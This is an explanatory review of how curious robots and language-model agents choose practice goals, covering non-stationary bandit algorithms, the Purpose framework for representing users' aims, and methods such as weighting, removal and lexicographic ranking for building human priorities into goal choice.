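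*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) distinguishes *rested* arms, whose payoffs change only when the learner pulls them, from *restless* arms, whose payoffs change regardless of what the learner does. In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) give examples of both from recommender systems. A listener tires of a genre because the system keeps recommending it, whereas some content goes out of date whether or not the system recommends it.

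Cup stacking is mostly a rested arm, since its learning progress shrinks as the robot practises. It becomes restless if the user replaces the cups with ones of a different shape. *CURIOUS* tested this kind of outside change by shifting the robot's perception of one cube late in training, which spoiled its skill at pushing that cube. Over ten runs, robots that chose goals by learning progress regained 95% of their earlier performance after 43,000 episodes on average, compared with 78,000 for robots that chose at random.

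Learning in a shared neural network doesn't fit either category, because practising one goal changes the payoffs of others. In CURIOUS, a single network learned the achievable goals in about 250,000 episodes, while separate networks for each kind of goal took about 450,000 even though they shared their experience. But the shared network also tended to forget. In one run, the robot got worse at lifting cubes after about 80,000 episodes, which raised its absolute learning progress on lifting enough that it began practising lifting again.

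How quickly a robot notices a change in its progress depends on how it estimates that progress. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a system called Teacher-Student, which fits a straight line to recent scores and uses the slope instead of comparing averages. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their moving averages lag behind the true values.

### Algorithms for changing payoffs

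The CURIOUS rule is simple, but Colas and colleagues do not derive a regret bound for it. Several bandit algorithms have such bounds, and most of these algorithms extend methods designed for fixed payoffs.

The best-known of these methods is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. After pulling each arm once, it always pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar X_t(i) + B\sqrt{\frac{\xi \log t}{N_t(i)}}$$

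where $\bar X_t(i)$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $N_t(i)$ is its number of pulls, $B$ is the largest possible payoff and $\xi$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. An arm with 4 pulls gets five times the bonus of an arm with 100, so the algorithm tries neglected arms without choosing at random.

Old data can mislead a learner once payoffs change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated 10,000 pulls on three arms. Two arms had fixed payout probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The third had a probability of 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it rose to 0.9. Ordinary UCB found the improved arm quickly but kept choosing it long after its payoff fell, because the earlier rewards kept its average high. If a learner has pulled an arm 2,000 times at 0.9 and the arm then drops to 0.4, it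 takes about 8,000 more pulls to bring the overall average down to 0.5.

Garivier and Moulines analyse two remedies. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past payoff by $\gamma$ in each round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a payoff from 100 rounds ago has about 37% of the weight of a new one. Sliding-window UCB gives full weight to payoffs from the last $\tau$ rounds and ignores earlier ones. Both did better than ordinary UCB in the simulation and in another where an arm's payoff rose and fell smoothly.

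EXP3 assumes almost nothing about how payoffs are generated, and its guarantee holds even if an adversary fixed them in advance to mislead the learner. It keeps a weight for each arm and chooses at random, mostly in proportion to the weights. After each pull, it increases the chosen arm's weight according to the payoff divided by the probability of choosing that arm, which compensates for arms it seldom tries. The guarantee compares EXP3 with the best single arm in hindsight, which is a weak benchmark if no arm stays good for long. The switching variant, EXP3.S, gives every arm a small share of the total weight in each round, so a neglected arm's weight can recover quickly. Its guarantee holds against a benchmark that changes arms.

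Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average payoff, draws one value at random from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For payoffs of 0 or 1, the distribution depends on a count of successes and a count of failures. The forgetting version shrinks both counts slightly each round. If it shrinks them by 5%, an arm's counts never total more than about 20, so the algorithm never becomes certain enough to stop exploring. The forgetting version needs its own mathematical analysis because the bounds for discounted UCB apply to a rule that adds a bonus instead of drawing at random.

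In the table below, $\Upsilon$ is the number of rounds at which payoffs change, and the last column leaves out constant factors.

| Algorithm | Assumption about payoffs | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UCB | They never change | $\log T$ |
| Discounted UCB | They change abruptly $\Upsilon$ times, whatever the learner does | $\sqrt{\Upsilon T}\,\log T$ |
| Sliding-window UCB | Same as discounted UCB | $\sqrt{\Upsilon T \log T}$ |
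| EXP3.S | They have a known range, and the benchmark switches arms up to $\Upsilon$ times | $\sqrt{\Upsilon K T \log (KT)}$ |

Quadrupling the number of changes therefore roughly doubles the regret. Garivier and Moulines also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ when payoffs may change abruptly, so these methods are close to the best possible. Ordinary UCB is much worse, since its regret can grow at least as fast as $T/\log T$ even when payoffs change only twice.

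A bound like this guarantees that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero in a long enough run, provided that changes stay rare. The full bound for EXP3.S, for payoffs between 0 and 1, is

$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{KT\,(\Upsilon \log(KT) + e)}$$

With four arms, two changes and 10,000 rounds, the bound comes to about 2,560, or 0.26 per round. With a million rounds, it is 0.03 per round. The household robot's learning progress never exceeded 0.30 in the table above, so a guarantee of losing at most 0.26 per round would mean very little. A designer who knew the maximum payoff in advance could rescale the payoffs and get a tighter bound.

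These guarantees also hold only if the designer knows roughly how often payoffs will change. For sliding-window UCB over 10,000 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, the recommended window is about 300 rounds if payoffs will change four times, and about 60 if they will change a hundred times. Seznec and colleagues describe a later algorithm, AdSwitch, that achieves the best possible rate without this information.

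Counting changes is a poor fit for learning progress, which usually shifts a little with every attempt. If progress on one goal falls smoothly from 0.30 to zero over 10,000 rounds, there are 10,000 changes, and a bound based on their number guarantees nothing. An alternative bound, which Seznec and colleagues also review, depends on the total size of the changes. It takes the largest change in any arm's payoff between one round and the next and adds these up to a total $V$, which is only 0.30 here. The best achievable regret then grows as

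$$(V K T^2)^{1/3}$$

With four goals, that is about 490 rather than 10,000, ignoring constants and the level of noise. Discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB and EXP3.S can all achieve this rate in $T$ if the designer knows $V$ in advance.

### When the learner's own choices change the arms

All these guarantees are for restless arms, except the one for the rule designed for fixed payoffs. They compare the learner with a rival that picks the best arm at each moment, and they assume that both face the same payoffs. That assumption fails if practice changes the payoffs. After a month of stacking cups, the robot has little left to learn about cups, but a rival that spent the month on laundry would still have everything to learn about them.

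Suppose a robot has 100 practice sessions. Stacking cups brings 1 point of progress per session for the first 50 sessions spent on it, and then nothing. A borrowed puzzle brings half a point per session, but its owner takes it back after session 50. A robot that always picks the best arm available stacks cups for 50 sessions, earns 50 points, and then has nothing left to learn. Its regret by the restless measure is zero, because each choice was the best available at the time. It could have earned 75 points by practising on the puzzle first, because the cups would still have been there afterwards.

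Seznec and colleagues therefore define regret as the difference between the learner's total payoff and that of the best possible sequence of choices. By this measure, the robot above lost 25 points. But if the progress on cups had never run out, it would have lost 25 points by starting with the puzzle. The robot can't tell in advance which case it is in. Seznec and colleagues prove that when some arms decline with use and others with time, every learning algorithm has a worst case in which its regret over $T$ rounds is at least about $T/8$. In that case, its average regret per round doesn't shrink to zero as $T$ grows.

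The problem is easier if every arm declines for the same kind of reason. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* describes a result that pulling the arm with the highest last payoff is close to optimal when all the arms are rested, their payoffs can only fall, and there is no noise. With noise, the problem is harder and algorithms for restless arms do poorly, though *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (2022) cites a sliding-window method, designed for rested arms, whose regret grows roughly as $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

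RAW-UCB, the algorithm Seznec and colleagues propose, works for either kind of decline without needing information about which one is occurring. For each arm, it calculates an upper confidence bound from the last pull, the last two pulls, the last three and so on, and uses the lowest. This is safe if payoffs only fall, because an average of past payoffs can then only overestimate the next one. The algorithm's regret is close to the lowest possible for both kinds of decline.

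But learning progress often rises before it falls, as in the paper-folding example, where the rule of taking the largest immediate gain failed. RAW-UCB would treat the early failures as evidence that folding paper will never produce progress. Seznec and colleagues note that no algorithm can match their results if rewards can also rise.

A separate line of theory assumes that an arm gives more reward the more often the learner pulls it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) studies such bandits, with the study of several topics as an example. The reward then corresponds to competence, not to the change in competence. A robot rewarded in this way would have reason to keep stacking cups after mastering the task.

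None of these theories covers an agent whose practice on one goal can raise or lower its competence on many others. The algorithms may still work well in such an agent, but only experiments can establish this.

### Language-model agents that use bandits

Some recent agents built on language models use bandit algorithms to decide what to try next. The model stays fixed, and the agent improves by changing its notes and the rules for using them.

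In *AEL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) use Thompson sampling to choose among ways of retrieving memories, not among goals. They point out that ordinary Thompson sampling does not track changing conditions, because old data dominate its estimates. To address this, they have a language model review recent failures from time to time, without changing the counts. If all the options are doing badly, the model designs a new one, which joins the bandit's options with no history.

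These reviews helped when changed conditions required a new option. In a test on sorting customer-support tickets, where the style of the tickets changed in stages, accuracy was 84% with the reviews and 71% with Thompson sampling alone. In a test on news articles, the topics changed but the best way of retrieving memories stayed much the same, and the reviews made no difference. The choice of bandit algorithm also seems to have mattered little. When the researchers replayed the rewards from an investment task, Thompson sampling earned an average of 0.490 per episode, exactly as much as taking the options in turn. Always using the option that turned out best in each run would have earned 0.547.

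Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give goals a more direct role in *APEX*. They found that agents that learn from their own notes often settle into a routine that earns moderate rewards and stop looking for anything better. They therefore give the agent a map of milestones, such as collecting a lantern in a text adventure, that shows which milestones depend on others. Each milestone whose prerequisites the agent has already met is an arm of the bandit. The payoff is points in the game, including part of the credit for later milestones that the chosen one makes possible, so the agent pursues an outside score rather than its own learning progress.

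The choice of algorithm strongly affected the score here. On the game Zork1, APEX's average score over the last five of 50 episodes was 73 with Thompson sampling, 60 with UCB, and 48 with a rule that usually took the best-scoring milestone and occasionally chose at random. On Ztuu, the scores were 29, 12 and 1, in the same order. APEX also adds new arms by regularly prompting a language model to propose milestones that the agent has had the chance to try but hasn't. Without these proposals, its score on Ztuu fell from 29 to 5.

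APEX gives equal weight to all of a milestone's past rewards, although the agent's chances of reaching that milestone should change as its notes improve. Li and colleagues did not test a version that gives less weight to older rewards, so we can't tell from their scores whether that would help.

An untried milestone in APEX gets an infinite score, so the agent attempts it before any milestone it has already tried. UCB similarly starts by pulling every arm once. In a text adventure, a bad choice can lose points or use up 40 of an episode's 120 steps before the agent gives up on it, but the next episode restarts the game. If a household robot worked this way and its language model proposed opening the medicine cabinet, the robot would try that before any goal it had already practised, and could spill the pills before it had any estimate of the goal's value.

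## How can a person's aims be represented inside the agent?

Neither learning progress nor a bandit algorithm reflects what the household robot's user wants. For the user's wishes to influence what the robot chooses, the robot must represent them in some form. That representation has to be general enough to apply in any home and still lead to something definite in each. An instruction like "put the wool in the left basket" is too specific, because the next home may have one basket or none.

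The fullest formal account of an internal counterpart to a person's aims is the Purpose framework, which Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues first set out in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024). They define a purpose as what a designer or user wants the robot to learn, do or avoid. In 2025 they heavily revised the paper and retitled it *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*. The work is part of PILLAR-Robots, a project that also plans to develop algorithms by which a robot acquires a purpose, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds. The framework itself consists mostly of definitions, which describe what a robot would have inside it if it had understood its user correctly but don't specify how it would reach that understanding.

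### From a purpose to a goal in one particular home

A person's purpose might be to have fruit sorted into different containers. The robot's internal counterpart of this purpose is a desire, and neither is tied to a particular kitchen. The desire becomes a concrete goal only in a given kitchen, such as bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case, or apples in the pot and pears on the plate. Baldassarre and colleagues call each setting a domain and count the robot's body as part of it, so the same kitchen is a different domain for a robot with one arm than for a robot with two.

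For the household robot, the levels might look like this:

| | First home | Second home |
|---|---|---|
| User's purpose | Laundry sorted for washing | Laundry sorted for washing |
| Robot's desire | Clothes grouped by how they should be washed | Clothes grouped by how they should be washed |
| Concrete goal | Wool in the left basket, cotton in the right | Wool on the chair, cotton in the bag |

A robot's desires come in two kinds. A need is a desire the designer builds in before the robot leaves the factory, such as keeping the battery charged. A mission, such as sorting the laundry, is a desire the robot acquires later, usually from its user.

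Curiosity also counts as a need. In the 2025 version, its utility can be proportional to how much the robot expects an experience to reduce the uncertainty in its model of the world. Learning progress therefore still counts in the framework, but other desires can outweigh it if they have enough priority.

The 2025 version mostly replaces "desire" with "robot purpose". "Desire" is clearer, because the difficulty is that the robot's version of an aim may differ from the person's.

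### How a mission gets its value

The formal definitions start from the person. Let $E_h$ be the set of descriptions in which a person thinks about outcomes, such as "laundry sorted" or "cabinet open". A utility function $U_h$ gives each description a number, which is positive for outcomes the person wants and negative for those the robot should avoid. The purpose is the set of descriptions to which the person is not indifferent:

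$$P = \{e \in E_h : U_h(e) \neq 0\}$$

The household robot's user might give "laundry sorted" a utility of 1, "cabinet open" a utility of −5, and everything else zero (the numbers are invented).

A need works the same way, except that the designer writes the utility function directly into the robot. For a mission, the robot has to get its values from the user. It has its own set of descriptions, $E_r$, which may look nothing like the user's. An alignment function $A$ translates each of the robot's descriptions into one of the person's. The mission consists of the robot descriptions whose translations belong to the purpose, and each inherits the utility of its translation:

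$$M = \{m \in E_r : A(m) \in P\}, \qquad U_r(m) = U_h(A(m))$$

The robot might describe a scene as "white box on wall, door ajar". If $A$ translates this as "cabinet open", the scene inherits a utility of −5 and the robot has a reason to avoid it. If $A$ translates it as "cupboard open", the scene inherits a utility of 0, and the robot treats the medicine cabinet like any other furniture, even though the user has stated the ban and the robot has a record of it.

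Baldassarre and colleagues count the robot and the person as aligned if the same states of the world satisfy both of them in each domain, even if they represent those states differently. The user can recognise wool by its label and the robot by its texture, as long as the same jumpers end up in the same basket. But the robot's utilities can only reflect differences that it can perceive. If a wool jumper and an acrylic one produce identical sensor readings, $A$ receives the same input for both and has to give them the same utility, even if the user would wash them differently.

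The 2025 version also allows missions that the robot invents as steps towards its other desires. For example, the household robot might practise opening doors so that it can move around the house or get into the laundry cupboard. These missions don't fit the definition above because no person has assigned them a utility, so the robot creates its own.

### Two standards of success

A user who wants the laundry sorted tonight needs a robot that can do it in one acceptable way. A user who intends to say later which basket is for what needs a robot that can do it in all of them. Baldassarre and colleagues give each case its own condition. Let $G_h$ be the set of states in a given home that fulfil the purpose as the person sees it, let $C(s)$ be the robot's competence at bringing about state $s$, and let $\delta$ be the lowest acceptable competence. In the first case, the robot has to master at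 least one such state:

$$\exists\, s \in G_h : C(s) > \delta$$

In the second, it has to master all of them, or as many as it can:

$$\forall\, s \in G_h : C(s) > \delta$$

To train the robot, they turn each condition into a quantity to maximise. For the first, it is the robot's competence on its best state. For the second, it is the average competence over all the states that count:

$$\max_{s \in G_r} C(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{|G_r|}\sum_{s \in G_r} C(s)$$

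(The paper uses integrals for the average, because arrangements of objects can vary continuously.)

Suppose a user might want the wool in any of three baskets. One robot succeeds 95% of the time with the left basket and 10% of the time with each of the others, while a second succeeds 70% of the time with all three. The first robot is better if the user wants the left basket tonight (0.95 against 0.70), but the second is better if the user hasn't yet decided, because its average over the three baskets is higher (0.70 against 0.38). Averages can also hide failures. A robot that always succeeds at nine arrangements but never at a tenth averages 0.9, yet it doesn't meet the condition of mastering them all.

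The average is a special case of $J(\theta)$, the formula for two-phase learning, in which goals that serve the purpose get equal weights and all others get zero. The framework thus adds a way for people's wishes to determine the weights, which the formula lacked.

But the two conditions use $G_h$, while the quantities the robot maximises use $G_r$, the set of states that the *robot* treats as fulfilling the purpose. The two sets match only if the alignment function is correct. If a person wants laundry sorted by fabric but the robot treats sorting by colour as the goal, it can get a perfect training score without separating wool from cotton, and the score would not reveal the mistake.

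Prohibitions fit these formulas badly. The purpose includes every outcome with nonzero utility, even if that utility is negative. Under a literal reading, a robot would therefore meet the first condition for success if it could reliably open the forbidden cabinet. Baldassarre and colleagues avoid this by assuming, for simplicity, that the user values every state in the purpose equally. They also describe a reward that gives the robot the inherited utility of each state it reaches, which would be −5 for opening the cabinet. Even so, mastery is the wrong measure for a prohibition, because the robot can also break one by accident.

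### The robot that visits at night

Baldassarre and colleagues show how the parts work together with a thought experiment about a robot in a home with a person and a battery charger. In the 2025 version, the robot has one need, to keep its battery charged, and one mission, to be near a smiling person during the day. It multiplies the utility of each desire by a priority and adds the results. The mission's priority starts at 10, and the designer has fixed the need's priority at 2.

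In the first two trials, which take place during the day, the robot visits the person and neglects its battery. Visits are worth nothing at night, so in the third trial it goes to the charger. In the fourth, it passes the sleeping person on its way to the charger and disturbs them.

The user makes two changes after seeing this. Lowering the mission's priority to 5 makes the robot recharge more readily. Under the original priorities, the robot chose charging only when it was worth more than five times as much as a visit, and now two and a half times is enough. The user also adds a penalty for approaching people at night (−10 in the 2024 version). From then on, the robot visits by day, recharges when its battery runs low, and keeps away from the bed at night.

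The robot did not break any instruction when it disturbed the sleeper, because night visits had a utility of zero, which gave it no reason to seek or avoid them. In this framework, anything without a penalty is permitted. A utility of zero can mean that the user has considered an outcome and doesn't mind it, or that the user has never thought about it, and the robot can't tell which.

The new penalty closes only one of the gaps. It applies at night, so if the person naps in the afternoon, the robot can still roll past the bed. A user could go on adding penalties indefinitely. The 2024 version mentions robots that search someone's bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room, and each would need its own penalty. Giving every unmentioned outcome a negative utility would solve the problem in principle, but it would also punish the robot for exploring, and exploration is the reason for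 building such a robot.

The user found the missing instruction only because the robot did the wrong thing and somebody noticed. That is tolerable when the mistake only interrupts a night's sleep, but it is a poor way to discover that nobody told the robot about the pills. It also doesn't work for mistakes that happen while the user is out.

The penalty for night visits belongs to the same mission as the daytime visits, so the robot multiplies it by the same priority. If the user wanted fewer visits and lowered that priority from 5 to 1, the penalty would also fall to a fifth of its strength. A prohibition is safer as a separate desire with its own priority.

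### Where the translation comes from

The robot knows its user's wishes only through the alignment function, which the framework assumes exists. Baldassarre and colleagues write from the viewpoint of an outside observer who can see the person's utilities, the robot's descriptions and the state of the world. The robot sees only its own side and has no access to the person's utility function $U_h$, so it can't evaluate $U_h(A(m))$.

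The 2025 version suggests that a robot could infer missions from examples, either by observing arrangements that satisfy the user or by finding some itself and asking the user to approve them. This takes a lot of the user's time, and a few examples rarely settle what the user has in mind. If the robot sees three baskets of cream-coloured wool, it can't tell whether the colour or the material matters.

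Alternatively, the person and the robot could share a language. This is quicker, but they may agree on words without agreeing on what the words refer to. For example, both may accept the sentence "delicates go in a separate basket". If the person means wool and silk, but the robot has learned from pictures that delicates are thin and lacy, it will put a thick wool jumper in with the towels. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect that solving it may take extensive human feedback.

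*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026), which shares two authors with the framework, uses language models for this step. The robot has a built-in need to seek clarification until it has a coherent account of what its user wants. One language model asks the user questions and rewrites the request until the user approves the wording. It can also reply that the task is impossible for this robot. A second model breaks the agreed description into missions, each with a weight. A third writes a drive for each mission, a formula for how urgently the robot should act on it. The drive should be zero only when the mission is complete.

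The researchers tested this on three tabletop tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets, and stacking cylinders by size. For each, they wrote 15 vague requests, such as "Sort the cylinders on the table", along with a detailed description of what the user really wanted. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, the vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6 against the detailed descriptions. Conversation with the user raised the scores substantially for all three tasks. Showing the system a picture of the desired result made little difference to the final score, but it cut the average conversation from 4.5 rounds to 3. Without a picture, some conversations took up to 11 rounds.

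In the next stage, the system wrote drives from descriptions the user had already approved, and an expert checked them. For the stacking task, 6 out of 15 attempts produced invalid drives, which Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute to ambiguities that remained in the approved text. A user can therefore agree that a description is what they meant and still get a robot that pursues something else. The researchers noticed that ambiguous descriptions tend to yield different drives each time the system runs, and they suggest using that variation as a sign that the robot should ask more questions.

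Even drives that passed the check can leave gaps. The description for the apple task puts the red apple on the right side of the table, where its horizontal position $x$ is greater than 0.5. In simplified form, the system's drive for this is

$$\max(0,\ 0.5 - x)$$

The drive is 0.3 when the apple is at 0.2, and zero when the apple is anywhere beyond 0.5. The formula doesn't require the apple to stay on the table, so the drive would also be zero if the apple rolled off the right-hand edge and the robot could still locate it.

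The same set of drives includes one that reaches zero only when the robot is holding the red apple and another that reaches zero only when it is holding the green one. When both apples are in place and the gripper is empty, the user is satisfied but neither of these drives is zero. Unless some other part of the robot's software retires missions once they have served their purpose, the robot still has a drive to pick the apples up again. The weights are also odd, because placing the green apple has a weight of 0.8 and placing the red one 0.4 merely because the green apple comes later in the sequence.

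Despite this, the complete system worked on a different and fairly simple task. The robot had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently finished in three or four steps, close to the minimum possible. The result is encouraging, but it covers one task on one table, and the researchers wrote all the requests in the earlier tests themselves. Members of the public might write vaguer requests or approve a description without reading it closely.

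### Finding the goal in the room

Even a perfect mission doesn't tell the robot what to do in a particular home. Baldassarre and colleagues call this the purpose-goal grounding problem. They suggest the robot should first recognise the objects around it, then work out which of them the mission concerns, and finally generate arrangements of those objects that would fulfil it. Cartoni and colleagues built a robot that uses a language model for the second step. The model picks out the objects relevant to a spoken request so that the robot can concentrate its practice on them.

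Each step can go wrong separately. The robot may fail to see a sock under the bed. It may see the sock but not count it as laundry, or mistake a costume hanging on the wall for laundry. It may also identify the objects correctly but propose a useless arrangement, such as wool and cotton in separate piles on a wet bathroom floor. Any of these mistakes can make a robot pursue the wrong goal even though it has the right desire. To the user, this looks the same as a robot with the wrong desire, but it needs a different remedy, because repeating that the laundry matters won't help a robot that can't recognise a sock.

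The framework also lets the robot discover goals while exploring, by recording any state with a high utility as a goal for that home and then practising reaching it. This works for outcomes the person wants, since finding a well-sorted basket by accident does no harm. But a robot that learns only by experience which door leads to the medicine has to open that door once. To obey a prohibition, it needs to recognise the forbidden state in advance, by reasoning about what it sees or by simulating an action before taking it.

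### What to build in from the start

A robot can misunderstand a mission when it learns it through conversation with the user, so the designer might prefer to build in the most important rules as needs, which don't depend on such a conversation. Baldassarre and colleagues recommend this for ethical and safety constraints, often with a higher priority than any mission. Some needs don't require a representation of the aim. In the 2025 version, for example, a reflex that steers the robot around obstacles counts as an implicit need.

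One weakness of needs is that the robot still has to apply them in the particular home it is in. A designer can build in the rule "leave medicines alone" at the factory, but the robot has to recognise medicines with whatever perception it has, and it may not recognise them if someone keeps them in a biscuit tin.

The other weakness is that a need can't adapt. If the user comes home from hospital unable to stand and asks for painkillers, a robot with a built-in ban on fetching them will refuse, and the user can't change that. The problem is milder in the day-and-night scenario, where the need to recharge always has a priority of 2. The user can't solve the battery problem by raising that priority and has to lower the priority of company instead. With five missions, the user might have to lower the priority of all five.

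Duro and Santucci, who both worked on the framework, now doubt that any mix of built-in and taught goals will be complete. With van Lier and colleagues, they argue that designers may be unable to encode or teach human values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

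## How can human priorities be built into the choice of goals?

The robot's representation of what its user wants, whether a built-in need or a learned mission, still has to affect which goal the robot picks next. Under the CURIOUS rule, the household robot made 48.6% of its attempts on the forbidden medicine cabinet and 12.3% on the laundry. A designer can change a rule like this in five places.

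| Intervention | Change to the rule |
|---|---|
| Removal | Take a goal off the list of candidates |
| Weighting | Multiply each goal's learning progress by a priority |
| Added reward | Add a term for what people want to the term for learning |
| Ranking | Serve the most important aim first, and let lesser aims decide only among the options that remain |
| Reservation | Set aside a share of practice for human-specified goals |

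### Weights and removal

If the user gives each goal $i$ a priority weight $w_i$, the probability of choosing it becomes

$$p(i) = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{w_i\,ALP(i)}{\sum_j w_j\,ALP(j)}$$

where $ALP$ is absolute learning progress, $N$ is the number of goals and $\epsilon$ is the share of random choices, still 0.2. The table below uses the same progress figures as before (0.20 for cups, 0.05 for laundry, 0.30 for the cabinet and 0 for paper). In every column after the first, laundry has a weight of 4, and cups and paper have a weight of 1.

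| Activity | No weights | Cabinet weight 0.25 | Cabinet weight 0 | Cabinet removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 34.1% | 38.7% | 45.0% | 46.7% |
| Sorting laundry | 12.3% | 38.7% | 45.0% | 46.7% |
| Opening the cabinet | 48.6% | 17.6% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Folding paper | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

The weights triple the laundry's share, but with a weight of 0.25 on the cabinet, more than one in six of the robot's attempts still go to it, although its user has forbidden it. Even a weight of zero leaves the cabinet 5%, because the weight does not multiply the exploration floor $\epsilon/N$. Removing the cabinet from the list prevents these attempts, and the other three activities then share the floor.

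Removal is the only one of the five interventions that guarantees the robot will never make opening the cabinet its goal. The robot can still open it by accident, and the designer has to keep those openings out of hindsight relabelling. If an agent invents its own goals, a filter has to check each new one and reject rewordings of the forbidden goal, such as "see what is in the white box on the wall".

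Removing goals also gives the robot no information about which of the remaining goals matter. Without the weight on laundry, the robot would spend 70.7% of its attempts on cups and 22.7% on laundry. The robot needs the weights to reflect the user's priorities, but they set only how much a unit of progress on one goal counts relative to a unit on another, so they don't guarantee laundry any particular share of attempts. If progress on cups doubled to 0.40, laundry's share would drop from 46.7% to 33.3%, even though the user's priorities hadn't changed.

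Multiplication has a worse flaw. Once the robot has mastered laundry, its learning progress there is zero, so multiplying by a weight of 4 or even 4,000 still gives zero. The laundry's share falls to 6.7% and the cups' share rises to 86.7%. Pappalardo and colleagues had the same problem early in learning, when their agents had not yet made progress on the one goal that mattered.

A robot that chose goals by absolute learning progress would return to the laundry if its skill began to slip, but only until the skill recovered. Learning progress measures changes in skill, regardless of how useful a chore is to people, so a chore the robot has mastered counts for no more than one it can't learn.

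### Adding a reward for what people want

The obvious remedy is to add the user's priorities instead of multiplying by them. Each goal's score is then its learning progress plus a human-derived reward $h_i$:

$$\text{score}(i) = ALP(i) + h_i$$

The designer can set the bonus $h_i$ by hand or obtain it through preference-based reward learning, which fits a reward function to a person's choices between pairs of behaviours. A bonus of 0.30 for laundry still applies after the agent has mastered laundry. If the agent is making no learning progress on laundry or paper, its progress on cups is 0.20, and the cabinet is excluded, laundry still gets 54.7% of attempts.

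The same bonus has a different effect at different times, though. A bonus of 0.30 may be small compared with the progress available elsewhere when learning is fast, but it takes laundry to 84.1% once progress on cups has shrunk to 0.01. The designer therefore has to guess the scale of the robot's future learning progress to choose the bonus.

Penalizing a goal is riskier than removing it from the list, because when the penalty is added into the score, a large enough gain in learning progress can outweigh it. Suppose the cabinet stays on the list with a penalty of 0.30, which exactly cancels its present progress of 0.30. If a new latch then raises the progress to 0.50, the cabinet's score rises to 0.20, as high as the cups' score.

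In *Getting Priorities Right*, Al-Husaini and Rolf tested what happens when designers add curiosity to other rewards in this way. Their simulated agents moved around two gridworlds, one of 7 by 7 squares and one of 7 by 20. Each agent started in a sheltered corner containing a few small resources. Larger ones lay further away, among squares that did damage. The agent had to maintain its energy and physical health, and it also earned a novelty reward for entering squares it had seldom visited. In some runs, the researchers combined energy and health into one objective.

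One kind of agent maximised a weighted sum of everything. The other used a formula called C-MORE, in which $V_k$ is the expected future reward on objective $k$ and $c_k$ is a constant the designer chooses:

$$V = -\sum_k \exp\big(-(V_k - c_k)\big)$$

The constant works like a target. Al-Husaini and Rolf set it to 5 for energy and health and 0 for curiosity. When all the values are zero, a small gain in energy counts about 148 ($e^5$) times as much as the same gain in curiosity. Once energy reaches 5, with curiosity still at 0, the two count equally. The agent can't make up for a serious shortage of energy by collecting more novelty, as it could if the values were simply added. With everything at zero, an unlimited amount of novelty is worth less than raising energy by 0.01.

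Each agent ran for 100,000 steps in ten trials. In the small world with a single combined objective, the objective's running total was significantly negative 44% of the time with the weighted sum and 1% of the time with C-MORE. In the large world with separate objectives, the running total for energy was significantly negative 97% of the time with the weighted sum and 10% with C-MORE. For health, the figures were 58% and 2%. C-MORE's agents also found the distant resources faster in the small world and did about as well in the large one, so they achieved these results without exploring less.

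The comparison may overstate C-MORE's advantage, since a smaller weight on curiosity might have helped the other agents. It also concerns an agent's own upkeep in a toy world, where the agent chooses single moves rather than goals to practise. But it shows that simply adding objectives together can fail badly when curiosity is easy to satisfy and the other objectives are not.

### Putting aims in order

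C-MORE is a soft form of ranking, because a large enough deficit in curiosity would become as urgent as a deficit in energy. Strict ranking allows no such exchange. It is called lexicographic ordering because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it by repeated filtering. Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of all policies the agent could follow and $J_i(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$. The agent takes the objectives in order of importance, and for each one keeps only the policies that come close enough to the best:

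$$\Pi_{i+1} = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi_i : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_i} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \sigma_i \Big\}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is a tolerance. If it is zero, only the best policies for laundry pass the first filter, and cups matter only for breaking ties among them.

Ranking aims strictly guarantees that curiosity never makes the robot do worse on the user's top-ranked aim. The objection is that an aim that is never fully met blocks all the others. The robot could always sort jumpers a little more reliably, and options rarely tie exactly on the top aim, so it might never get to cups.

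The usual fix for strict ranking is to add thresholds. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes a scheme in which the user sets a threshold for each aim except the last, and the agent treats everything above that threshold as equally good. The agent compares $\min(u_i, \tau_i)$ instead of $u_i$, where $u_i$ is the value achieved and $\tau_i$ is the threshold. For example, one training schedule might leave the household robot with a competence of 0.95 at laundry and 0.20 at cups, and another with 0.93 and 0.85. Under strict ranking, the robot picks the first schedule because it is 0.02 better at laundry. With a laundry threshold of 0.90, the schedules tie on laundry, and the robot picks the second because it is better at cups.

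This works only if the robot can reach the threshold. A robot that can't tell wool from acrylic might never get beyond 0.85, and a threshold of 0.90 would then block the cups just as strict ranking did. The tolerance $\sigma_i$ avoids this because it is measured from the best the robot can do. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, "in 30 minutes" is a threshold, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is a tolerance. But a robot that is still learning doesn't know how good it could become.

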